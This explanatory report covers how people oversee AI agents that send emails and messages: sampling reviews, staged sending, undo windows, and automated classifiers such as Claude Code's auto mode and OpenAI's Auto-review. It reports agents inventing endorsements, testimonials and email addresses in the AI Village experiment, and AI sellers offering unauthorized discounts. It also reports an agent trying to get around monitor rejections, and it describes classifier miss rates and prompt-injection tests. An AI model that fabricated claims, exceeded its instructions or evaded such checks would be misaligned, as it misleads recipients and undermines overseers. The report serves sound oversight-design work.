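Both kinds of error appeared in AI Village, an experiment in which AI agents with their own computers and internet access pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models from 2025 tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors.

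One of the agents' goals was to reduce poverty, and they had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. They emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered, and it declined twice, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool. The agents repeated this claim in dozens of emails and exaggerated it, until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, even though Opus had a correct note of the refusal in its own memory. A person who knew about the refusal could have stopped the whole batch after reading one of these emails.

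Other inventions were specific to one recipient. When the agents promoted a puzzle game, Sonnet 4.5 claimed in an email to Wanderbots that it had followed their channel "for years". Someone would have had to read that particular email to catch the false claim.

In the puzzle game emails, most of the Claude agents stayed accurate for the first 5 to 10 messages, then began to invent things, such as testimonials from teachers. Someone who read the first five and approved the rest could have missed the problem. So the manager should wait until the agent has written the whole batch and then review a random sample of it.

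AI Village is an experiment, not a sales product, and newer models may do better. Results also differed between models of the same period. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each wrote seven emails for these goals. All of Gemini's were truthful, but GPT-5 invented endorsements.

Some errors affect only part of a batch. Microsoft's agent can write in 22 languages, and it might use an impolite form of address only in Korean. If 5% of the recipients get Korean emails, a random sample of 20 emails has a 36% chance of containing none in Korean. A better sample would include a few emails for each language and product, and someone who reads Korean would check the Korean ones.

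Fixed text makes errors in individual emails easier to find. In HubSpot's fixed sequences, the user writes the email and inserts "smart blocks", which the AI fills in for each contact. A review screen could show the fixed text once, followed by the 500 generated passages. If each passage took five seconds to read, the user could check them all in about 42 minutes, less time than it would take to read 149 complete emails.

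### Sending in stages, with a cap

A staged release limits the harm from errors that get past the reviewer. The agent sends a few messages, waits for replies and complaints, and continues only if nothing has gone wrong. Microsoft recommends testing with fewer than 25 prospects before expanding. A campaign of 500 emails might go like this:

1. The agent drafts all the first emails, and the manager reads a random sample plus a few from each language.
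2. The agent sends 25 and stops.
3. For a week, the manager reads the replies and watches for undeliverable addresses, unsubscribes and complaints.
4. The agent sends another 100 and stops again.
5. It sends the rest, at no more than 50 a day.

The first stage is good at exposing errors that all the emails share. Suppose one in ten people who receive a bad email complain. If all 25 emails contain the same mistake, the chance of at least one complaint is 93%. If only 2% of the emails are bad, the chance falls to about 5%. A week without complaints is therefore weak evidence that no email contains invented facts, because most people who get such an email delete it.

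Undeliverable addresses reveal a problem sooner. The Claude agents in AI Village had made up most of the email addresses they used, so only a few dozen of their emails reached anyone. If they had stopped after 25 emails, the bounces would probably have exposed the made-up addresses almost at once.

A daily cap limits how many people get a bad email before someone notices. If the cap is 50 emails a day and a complaint arrives after four days, at most 200 people have received the email. HubSpot users can set a maximum number of emails per contact and a minimum number of days between them, and custom instructions cannot override these limits. HubSpot's daily limit on new contacts applies only to those the agent suggests, so contacts that employees enroll themselves may not count toward it. LinkedIn's Hiring Pro, a separate product from Hiring Assistant, allows up to five InMails per job to candidates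 it has found, according to Social Media Today, which is few enough for a person to read every one.

Limits on sending times are useful for the same reason. HubSpot users can restrict sending to business days and certain hours. Microsoft's agent had no such setting when the company wrote its documentation, so it could send a wrong price all weekend while nobody was reading the replies.

The manager should decide in advance what would make her stop the messages. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a trial of AI sales chats on 100 websites. The trial's rules were to pause an agent on a site if more than 0.1% of its conversations contained an unauthorized offer, if complaints rose above three times the site's earlier rate, or if a reviewer thought a single incident could seriously harm a customer. Unauthorized discounts led to pauses on two sites, for five days in total.

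Users can tell Microsoft's agent to stop outreach from the company's customer database, but it keeps writing to everyone it has already contacted. To stop those conversations too, users have to pause all outreach.

In HubSpot, changes to a play affect only contacts who join it later. If the manager corrects a wrong price after the first 25 emails, those 25 people stay on the old version and may get the wrong price again in a follow-up. The agent's "Unenroll" button works only for contacts enrolled manually. The manager could unenroll the others with a workflow, HubSpot's tool for automating tasks.

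### Follow-ups and replies that nobody approved

A reviewer can read an agent's first emails before approving a campaign, but not its replies or adaptive follow-ups, because those depend on what each recipient does. If the agent sends up to four emails to each of 500 people, it may send 2,000 emails. A sample of 20 first emails would cover 1% of that total and include no follow-ups.

Even a follow-up that the user has read can be out of date by the time it is sent. Pin says a recruiter can schedule one follow-up InMail for 3 to 28 days later, in case the candidate doesn't answer. The company may have filled the job by then. A recipient may also have unsubscribed since the approval, so the software has to check for that before every email. In the sales tasks of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test environment for business agents, the surrounding software, rather than the agent, rejects contacts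 who have opted out and blocks unapproved emails from being scheduled.

Replies can also go to people who were never on the list. Microsoft's agent tracks the email thread rather than the original recipient. If a prospect forwards the agent's email to a colleague and the colleague writes back, the agent treats this as the same conversation, takes the colleague's name from the message and answers. It doesn't wait for others in the thread, so if a prospect copies in a colleague to ask for an opinion, the agent may answer first. When someone shows interest, the agent adds a human seller to the thread and leaves.

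The list can grow after approval. Once the user has connected Microsoft's agent to her company's customer database, every new lead becomes available for outreach. The agent's knowledge can also change, because it starts using an uploaded document immediately, before the user can test the effect. Microsoft warns that the agent may share content from such files with people who don't have access to them. If an employee uploads an internal price list by mistake, the next prospect who asks about prices might see figures from it.

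When prospects reply, they often want something, such as a lower price. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) tested AI sellers on simulated customers and found that the sellers occasionally offered discounts outside their product scripts, despite explicit instructions to follow the scripts. If an agent emailed such an offer, the company might have to honour it or argue with the customer.

Requiring approval for the agent's responses takes little time when few people reply. If 5% of 500 recipients reply, the manager has 25 responses to check, which takes about eight minutes at 20 seconds each. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), recruiters using Juicebox can choose whether to review the agent's first messages, but they must approve its drafted responses to candidates.

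### Published figures

A search found no published error, edit or complaint rates for agents that send sales or recruiting messages to people who haven't written first. The available figures mostly measure results. For example, HubSpot's performance page for its agent counts enrolled contacts, delivered emails, opens, clicks, replies and booked meetings, but not errors or complaints.

Another Microsoft product, the Sales Qualification Agent, can email hundreds of leads at once. Microsoft says it checked the quality of the outreach emails and improved the agent until the emails met a required pass rate, but it doesn't give the rate.

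LinkedIn's figures measure how candidates respond. Fortune (2025) reported that candidates accepted 36% of InMails when recruiters used Hiring Assistant and 28% when recruiters found the candidates themselves. Later that year, HR Brew (2025) reported a 73% increase in acceptance. A rise from 28% to 36% is only a 29% increase, so the two reports must use different comparisons. Neither figure shows whether the messages were accurate, and an invented compliment might even raise the acceptance rate.

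The closest measured error rates come from Tannenbaum's trial of two AI agents on a website where visitors started the chats themselves. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells one of the agents, Javo. The other agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same tools and instructions. Auditors read 2,000 conversations from each and found unsupported claims about products or policies in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's. A filter had checked prices, discounts and statements about store policy before visitors saw them.

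A conversation contains several messages, so a larger share of conversations than of messages contains an unsupported claim. The median conversation had eight messages with Javo and six with GPT-5.2. If the agent sent half of them and errors were independent, about 0.6% of Javo conversations of that length and 1.7% of GPT-5.2's would contain an unsupported claim, or about three and eight in every 500.

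Complaints were no more common with Javo than without an agent (0.18 versus 0.20 per 1,000 visitors). But only about 8% of visitors used the chat, so even a considerable rise in complaints among them would have been hard to see in the total. People who get an unsolicited email may also complain more readily than people who chose to open a chat.

The trial's offline tests also suggest that sales results can't replace error rates, because an agent can get worse at handling tasks within a store's policies without selling less. Tannenbaum tested a version of Javo trained without the examples that teach it to respect a store's rules. It scored 7.13 out of 10 with simulated customers, about the same as the finished version's 7.01. But on a separate test of handling store tasks within policy, it succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the finished version.

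## Undo windows and delayed sending

With an undo window, the service holds each message for a set time, during which the sender can cancel it. If she does nothing, the message goes out, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale of automation. A sales manager who releases 25 emails can therefore stop one that contains a mistake before it reaches customers, instead of learning of the mistake from their complaints.

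### Holding a message before it leaves

Clicking "Send" in Gmail starts a timer and shows an "Undo" button. If the user clicks it before the timer ends, the email reopens as a draft. The word "undo" is slightly misleading, because the email hasn't left yet. Microsoft's *Undo Send in Outlook for Mac* explains that the feature "doesn't offer true message recall" and only makes the app wait before sending.

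When Google made this a formal setting in 2015, it was off by default for most people, according to Google's *Undo Send for Gmail on the web* (2015). Gmail users now get five seconds by default and can choose up to 30, as Levine (2023) explains in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. Outlook's limits depend on the version:

| Program | Longest hold | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 30 seconds | On by default at 5 seconds |
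| Outlook.com, personal accounts | 10 seconds | The user turns it on |
| Outlook for Mac | 2 minutes | The user sets the delay |
| Classic Outlook for Windows | 2 hours | The user writes a rule for outgoing mail |

Microsoft's *Recall or replace an email message that you sent in Outlook* gives the limit for personal accounts. Bowdoin College's help page *Undo Send or Add a Short Delay to Outgoing Email in Outlook* lists a limit of 30 seconds for work accounts on the web. The two-hour rule exists only in the older Outlook program. In *Setting a Delay to All Outgoing Emails in New Outlook*, Wilhelmi (2026) asked on Microsoft's forum when the new version would get such a rule, and a moderator replied that Microsoft had announced no date.

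These windows may not cover messages sent by an agent. Google's developer reference describes the command that sends a draft only as sending it to the recipients, so developers shouldn't assume that Gmail's "Undo" button applies to emails sent through a connector. Other software can also remove the button. The Gmail add-on Playbooks turns off both undo and scheduled sending while its tracking feature is on.

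Developers can instead build the delay into the agent's own software. *Cordon* (2026) describes an "effect outbox" that records each outgoing action's destination, payload and status. The software can cancel an entry while it is pending, but not after releasing it.

An outbox can also hold an email until the rest of a task has succeeded. Suppose an agent writes an email telling guests that a meeting has moved, then fails to change the calendar. If the email is still in the outbox, the software can cancel it so that no guest receives the wrong time.

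*Atomix* (2026) tested this kind of hold with a real mail and web destination. Each design handled 500 messages it should have stopped, for example because a tool had failed or the agent had used outdated information, and 500 it should have sent. Atomix's full design and two alternatives stopped all the bad messages, and every design delivered all the good ones. The count excludes messages that the outside service sent before the software had recorded the call. Software triggered the cancellations, so the test didn't measure whether a person would notice a mistake in time.

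A person may also cancel just as the timer runs out. If the service doesn't respond, the agent can't tell whether the message went out. If it then sends a corrected version, the recipient may get both. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows how an agent can avoid duplicates by getting evidence from the service before it retries.

*NaSh* (2025) proposes that services tell an agent how long it has to undo each call. When one service calls others, the earliest deadline could apply to the whole chain.

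### Recalling an email or deleting a post

Once the undo window closes, the sender needs the recipient's mail system to remove the email. Gmail offers no way to do this, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Microsoft's email service does, and in early 2023, 800,000 people a day tried to recall messages, with a success rate of 40%, according to Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall*.

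Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) reports a success rate of over 90% for its redesigned message recall. The feature can delete emails that recipients have already read, so a successful recall doesn't mean nobody saw the message. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* notes that copies forwarded by hand also survive.

Recall originally worked only within one organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that, from August 2026, an organisation could let chosen outside organisations recall emails from its mailboxes. The feature is off by default. The project manager could therefore recall an email to Daniel only if his company had already allowed hers to do so, and a sales agent that writes to strangers can hardly ever rely on recall.

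Recipients have reasons to be cautious about emails that can be removed after delivery. Practical 365 points out that someone may act on an email that later disappears, leaving no record of why they acted. An attacker could also send an email designed to mislead the recipient's AI assistant and then remove the evidence.

Chat services usually post a message immediately and let the user remove it afterwards. Slack gives the sender 15 seconds to "unsend" a message, according to its *Edit or delete messages*, but only on a desktop computer, and only if she hasn't left the conversation or started typing something else. Someone whose agent posts in the background will rarely meet those conditions. She can still delete the post later if the workspace allows it, but colleagues may have read it by then.

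According to Which?, the British consumer organisation, WhatsApp users have up to two days to delete a message for everyone, and the recipient sees a note that it was deleted. The chat service Zulip warns in *Edit or delete a message* that the text may already have gone out in email or phone notifications. It advises anyone who has posted a password to consider changing it even after deleting the message.

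Researchers disagree about whether deleting a message counts as undoing it. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives deleting a Slack message as an example of undo. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes a post to a public channel as irreversible, because the agent's software can't restore the previous state by itself. The second classification is safer for messages, because people who read a post before it was deleted can still remember it.

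*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) describes a related problem, "phantom compensation," in which the software reverses an action but an outside consequence survives. If an agent orders 500 parts instead of 50, the supplier may already have shipped them by the time a recall removes the email. The paper concludes that the only enforceable protection is to control whether and when an action becomes visible outside the system. Unlike a recall, a hold provides that control.

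### Why interface designers prefer undo to warnings

Interface designer Jef Raskin argued that people who keep seeing "Are you sure?" learn to click "OK" automatically (reported in Salon, 2000). His son Aza Raskin took up the argument in "Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo" (*A List Apart*, 2007). He wrote that after enough repetitions, people close a document and dismiss the warning in a single gesture, and notice the mistake only after making it.

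Raskin argued that making a warning more prominent only encourages people to dismiss it faster. Making them type something, such as the name of the item they want to delete, draws their attention to the typing and away from the decision. He concluded that software should let people act and then let them reverse the action. His model was Gmail, which moves a deleted email to the trash and immediately offers to bring it back.

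In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, Platt called confirmation completely ineffective. That claim is too strong for agents. Yan's participants blocked more than half of the unrequested actions, though they had few approval requests to judge.

Raskin was writing about lost work, which software can keep a copy of indefinitely. But an email has to be stopped before delivery, so the user has to notice the problem before then.

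People who press "Send" themselves have a good chance of catching a mistake before the undo window closes, because they are looking at the screen and have just read the message. One reader commented under Raskin's article that people who destroy their own work almost always realise it within a second or two. When an agent sends an email while the project manager is in a meeting, she hasn't clicked anything, so she has no mistake of her own to notice.

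She may also get used to notifications that an email will go out in 30 seconds. If she gets 50 a day, she can learn to swipe them away as automatically as she would click "OK". An undo window saves her the clicks, but a bad email still goes out if she isn't paying attention.

Patil and colleagues argue that people can often check an agent's results more easily than its proposed actions. This makes sense for code, which may be hard to understand until it runs, but an email has the same text before and after delivery, so it is no easier to check once sent. The researchers also note that people can't unsend an email after a certain time. For such actions, they propose limiting the possible damage, for instance by letting the agent read emails but not send them.

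### How long the window needs to be

A simple model shows how much the deadline matters. Let *τ* be the average time until the user notices a bad message, and *T* the length of the window. If she is equally likely to notice at any moment, given that she hasn't yet, the chance that she notices in time is

1 − *e*^(−*T*/*τ*)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the share of bad messages. For *τ* = 10 minutes, a 30-second window gives 1 − *e*^(−0.05), or about 5%, and a 30-minute window gives 1 − *e*^(−3), or about 95%.

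| Window | Average of 2 seconds to notice | Average of 10 minutes | Average of 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 92% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 30 seconds | Nearly 100% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 2 minutes | Nearly 100% | 18% | 2% |
| 5 minutes | Nearly 100% | 39% | 4% |
| 30 minutes | Nearly 100% | 95% | 22% |
| 2 hours | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 63% |

Gmail's default undo window is long enough for a user who notices her mistakes in two seconds, but it is almost useless if she checks her agent's work only every ten minutes or so. For her to catch 95% of the mistakes she would eventually notice, the window has to be about three times her average time to notice one.

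People don't check their phones at random. If the project manager looked at hers exactly every 20 minutes, her average delay would still be ten minutes, but a 20-minute window would let her catch everything she could notice, compared with 86% in the model. If she were in a two-hour meeting with her phone off, she would catch nothing during a 90-minute window that opened at the start.

The model also assumes that she eventually recognises every mistake. If she recognises only a third of them, as the physicians did in the MedStar simulation, a 30-minute window stops about 32% of all mistakes, and no window can stop more than a third.

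### What the delay costs

A longer hold catches more mistakes, but it also delays every good message. Let *B* be the loss that a review would prevent on average, which was $20 for the contract email and $0.05 for the routine note in the earlier example. If each minute of delay costs *k*, the gain from a window is

*B*(1 − *e*^(−*T*/*τ*)) − *kT*

This is largest when *T* = *τ* ln(*B*/(*kτ*)), where ln is the natural logarithm. If *k* is $0.10 and *τ* is ten minutes, the best window for the contract email is 10 × ln(20), or about 30 minutes. For the routine note, *B* is smaller than *kτ*, so any delay costs more than it saves and the agent should send immediately.

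In this example, a confirmation works better than the window for the contract email. It prevents the full $20 loss and costs about $1 in delay and $0.50 in review, for a net gain of $18.50. The window prevents $19 of the loss but costs $3 in delay and nearly $0.50 in review, for a net gain of about $15.50. Most of the difference is because a good email waits the full half hour even if the project manager has already read it. A "send now" button would raise the window's net gain to about $17.60.

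If she might not look at all, the choice also depends on whether an unread email or a missed deadline would do more harm.

Holds are especially awkward in live exchanges. If an agent writes six replies in a negotiation, a 30-minute hold on each adds three hours. If the other person writes again during a hold, the waiting reply may be out of date, so the software should stop it and let the agent revise it. Another reader of Raskin's article objected that any delay would annoy people who use email for urgent business. Bowdoin's guide suggests exempting high-priority emails, but an agent could make a serious mistake in those too.

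### Variants of the delay

The simplest design is a notification with a cancel button, which Gmail and Outlook offer for email that people send themselves. Pickrell's *5-Minute Email Send Delay Option* describes recruiting software that lets users turn on a longer delay, of five minutes, for individual emails. The delay isn't available for mass emails, where a single mistake would reach the most people.

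A scheduled digest would collect the agent's emails and show them together before a fixed sending time. The project manager could get the list at 4:30, and the emails could go out at 5:00. How often she checks her phone wouldn't matter as long as she read the list every day, but if she missed it once, the whole batch would go out unread. Outlook's scheduled sending already does part of this by letting a user hold an email until a chosen time and open it before then.

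Another option is to hold messages to new recipients for longer. Classic Outlook can approximate this with rules that delay delivery. UT Dallas' *Delayed Delivery for All Emails in Outlook's Desktop Version* explains that a rule can apply to a particular recipient or group, or to emails that contain a certain word. A user could also delay all emails except those to her regular contacts.

The safest variant cancels the message unless someone approves it in time. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a system for controlling agents in which certain actions wait for a person's answer, and the system can treat a missed deadline as a refusal. The agent can do other work in the meantime. This variant is a confirmation with a deadline, so the user again has to respond to every held message. A milder version could send the email when the timer ends, but only if the user has opened it.

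| Variant | If nobody looks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notification with a cancel button | The message goes out | The user may be away |
| Scheduled digest | The whole batch goes out | Every message waits for the set time |
| Longer hold for new recipients | The message goes out later | Mistakes to regular contacts get less time |
| Cancellation unless someone looks | The message doesn't go out | Good messages may never arrive |

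Some advice for developers leaves delays out. In its guide to agents that send email without review, Nylas, which provides email tools for developers, warns that nobody can recall a sent email and recommends five safeguards: a sending cap, a list of allowed recipients, protection against duplicates, a log and a kill switch. The switch is meant to stop further sending in under ten seconds. If the agent held each email for five minutes, the switch could also cancel those still waiting.

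A search found no study that compares undo windows with confirmations for agents' messages, or that measures how long people take to notice an agent's mistake. Email services could record how soon people click "Undo", but those records would include only mistakes that people noticed before the window closed. To estimate *τ* for agents, researchers could plant errors in agents' messages, hold the messages for several hours and record when each user cancels them.

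## Automated checks in place of human approval

If the project manager is in a meeting, she can't approve an email or cancel it before an undo window closes. With an automated check, a second model decides instead whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic has described in detail how this works in Claude Code's auto mode.

### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules settle most actions before the second model gets involved:

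1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and actions the user has already chosen to allow. It ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any command, because they would let dangerous commands skip the check.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, since the user can review and reverse them later.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. This includes calls to outside tools, so an email connector's send call would end up here.
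4. The classifier first gives a bare yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it judges the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
5. If the second judgment is also to block, Claude Code stops the call and tells Claude why. Claude then looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to ask because it is running without a user interface, it shuts down instead.

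The classifier first checks an action against more than twenty blocking rules, including one against sending internal data outside the organization. It then checks for exceptions, and finally whether the user authorized the action. Anything the agent chose to do by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction, so "should we tell Daniel?" wouldn't authorize an email to him.

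Anthropic later added rules that a user's request can't override. For example, it designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, much as she would have to send a "never send" email herself.

### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, because these might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls, such as the text of a web page or an incoming email, because these may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate program scans the results and warns Claude if they look like an attempt to take control of it.

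Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding Claude's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

For the project manager's email, such a classifier would receive the payload and her request to tell Daniel about Thursday's meeting. It could detect a second recipient she hadn't mentioned. But it wouldn't receive the address book or the earlier thread, because those are tool results, so it couldn't determine which of the two Daniels she meant, or whether the agent had found the address or made it up. Anthropic accepts the same gap in coding. If an agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine where the number came from.

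Software can fill some of these gaps by looking up facts. Claude Code now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, and passes the result to the classifier. Software could similarly look up whether an email's recipient works for the company and whether the user has written to that address before, and pass the results to a check on emails.

### False alarms and misses

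Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go too far, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgment only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both judgments | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

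The second judgment removed nearly all the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one example, the user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

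Requests to send emails are often just as vague. "Sort out the delivery date with Daniel" could authorize an agent to ask a polite question or to accept a late fee.

Counts of blocked actions don't show how often the check was right. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block, which Anthropic calls evidence that the check is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁵).

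### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic's tester study, in which the check blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people refused 13.6%, used an artificial setting. For its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June, starting with those its safety system had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data.

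A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on scored 7 for severity. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

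Sessions weren't randomly assigned to auto or manual mode. Anthropic recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. But auto mode sessions can run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more opportunities to do damage and could have made auto mode look worse than it is.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and 60 in each caused serious harm. If the system flagged all of the harmful sessions, plus 890 harmless ones in manual mode and 2,440 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto, even though the two modes were equally dangerous.

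To measure how much of the difference the check caused, Anthropic would have to randomly assign sessions to the two modes and look for harm in all of them, or in a random sample, not just in those its system had flagged.

### Synthetic attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the code and data it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

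The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is better evidence of general improvement, since Anthropic couldn't adjust the check to fit them. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find failures.

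Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test agents against 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but on average only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no check. The test is therefore better evidence that the models resist prompt injection than that auto mode prevents it.

The same test shows the benefit of OpenAI's equivalent check, Auto-review, more clearly. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two thirds. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

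### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can act without approval. It needs approval to do anything outside it. Auto-review sends requests for that approval to a second model, which assesses each one based on what the user wanted, the company's security rules and the action's likely effect.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 actions at OpenAI to illustrate how automated review reduces requests for human approval. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the rejected actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three, so people answered three requests instead of 720.

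A sandbox would eliminate fewer approval requests for an email agent. The agent could read and draft without approval, but every email it sent would leave the sandbox and need a decision.

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic cases of an agent going too far | 90.3% rejected |
| Synthetic prompt injections that ran outside code, leaked secrets or uploaded data | 99.3% rejected |
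| The same test with deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% rejected |

The first result measures how well Auto-review agrees with people, some of whom may have approved without reading. The researchers say many of the misses in the last row weren't very serious and that other researchers often agreed with the decision to allow them.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that they are fixing cases in which testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it shouldn't have. They don't expect this kind of system ever to provide guarantees.

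Blocking an action helps only if the agent doesn't work around the block. OpenAI tested what its models do after Auto-review rejects an action. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, and in 7.3% in an updated version of the test. Nearly all of these attempts repeated a similar action. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a rejection. Both companies stop an agent after repeated rejections, which limits how often it can reword and retry an email containing the same confidential figures.

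An automated check also has to receive the action. OpenAI's developer guide *Auto-review* says the feature applies only where Codex would otherwise have asked the user, so it reviews nothing if the user has turned off approval requests. In Claude Code, a narrow permission the user has granted also takes effect before the classifier. An email product built the same way would not check messages covered by a standing permission.

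### The only published test on outgoing messages

A search found one published test of an automated check that includes outgoing messages. OpenAI adapted Auto-review for dots, its always-on agents. To test it, the company had GPT-6 Astra edit records of its employees' dots so that they contained an action that was not allowed. For example, Astra could remove the words giving a user's permission, or make the dot send a message nobody had approved.

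OpenAI produced 30 such cases for each of six categories, including unauthorized communication and the disclosure of private data. It reports that the check generally performed well, but somewhat less well when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action. Anthropic found the same weakness in its own classifier. OpenAI deliberately made the cases difficult, so the check would probably do better on ordinary messages.

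Thirty unauthorized messages are too few to estimate the check's miss rate precisely. Even if the check had caught all 30, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. The test also measured only whether the user had permitted an action, so an email that the user had asked for but that quoted the wrong price would have counted as allowed.

Anthropic warns that Claude's automated check on emails sent through Gmail can miss risky actions, but we found no published miss rate. Users can choose to keep approving each email themselves. The warning also covers sharing files from Google Drive, which can expose as much information as an email.

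Companies could plant errors in their own messages and measure how many an automated check catches. This is easier than testing human reviewers, because a check can process thousands of emails, while people get tired and may resent being tested. Someone would still have to write realistic errors, including kinds the check is likely to miss.

### What a check can and can't judge

Whether a check can catch a bad email depends on where the evidence is. It may be in the email itself, in records that software can look up, or only in the user's head.

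| Problem | What reveals it | Can a check judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| The email contains a password | The text | Usually |
| The agent has copied in a stranger | The recipients and past emails | Yes, with access to the records |
| The user asked for a draft and the agent is sending it | The user's request | Usually |
| The attachment contains more than the user wanted to share | The request and the file's contents | Only if it can inspect the file |
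| The email gives the wrong day | The request, the thread or a phone call | Only if it has the right source |
| The tone is too cold for an upset client | The history between two people | Partly |
| The email reveals something a colleague said in confidence | A private conversation | It may spot a sensitive topic, but not the promise |
| The user has changed her mind | The user | No, unless she has told the agent |

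A model can detect a rude sentence, but it may have no record that Daniel, a supplier, likes blunt emails or that another supplier took offence at a joke last month. It may also miss a disclosure of private information. "Anna will be back in June" is harmless if everyone knows she is on holiday, but could reveal a medical leave she has told only her manager about.

A user's wishes can also change after she makes a request. The project manager might ask her agent to decline the supplier's offer, then meet Daniel in the corridor and accept it. The agent's email would still match her request, so it would pass a check that compares the two. If the agent asked her before sending, she would stop the email.

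Giving the check her whole mailbox would help with some of these cases, such as a wrong day that contradicts the thread, but not with the corridor conversation, which isn't in the mailbox. It would also expose the check to text written by outsiders, which is one reason Anthropic keeps such text away from its classifier.

People and automated checks may complement each other better for emails than for commands. In Anthropic's tester study, people stopped only six dangerous commands that the check allowed. Suppose an agent writes 20 bad emails, and a check could recognise the problem in only eight because the other 12 depend on things only the user knows. If the check catches 83% of those eight, it stops 6.6 of the 20 on average, or 33%. A user who catches a third of all 20 does about as well. Together they would stop about 11, or 55%, if their mistakes are independent.

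### Using the check to decide when to ask

The user has to review every email to get that 55%, which brings back approval fatigue. A compromise is to use the check to choose which emails she sees.

With a small change, Anthropic's two-step classifier could show a flagged email to the user instead of judging it a second time. If the error rates from coding carried over to an agent that sends 50 emails a day, the user would get about four needless questions a day, and the classifier would miss 6.6% of the agent's overreach. With both judgments, the classifier would block a good email only about once every five days, but it would miss 17% of the overreach.

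Either way, she wouldn't see an email whose only fault was one the check couldn't detect. Emails where such a fault would do real harm therefore still belong in the "ask first" tier. The check is better suited to routine notes to colleagues, where it can catch a pasted password even if it misses a wrong day.

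## Authorizing live phone calls

A person or an automated check can review an email before an agent sends it, but there is little time to review a spoken reply. In 2009 Tanya Stivers and colleagues compared ten languages and found that people answered yes-or-no questions after about a fifth of a second on average. On the phone, a silence of more than about a second can sound like reluctance or a bad line.

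Google built Duplex to phone businesses and make bookings. Leviathan and Matias (2018) explain in *Google Duplex* that people expect an instant response to something as simple as "hello?" In the most urgent cases, Duplex skipped its main neural network and used a faster approximation, so it could answer in under a tenth of a second.

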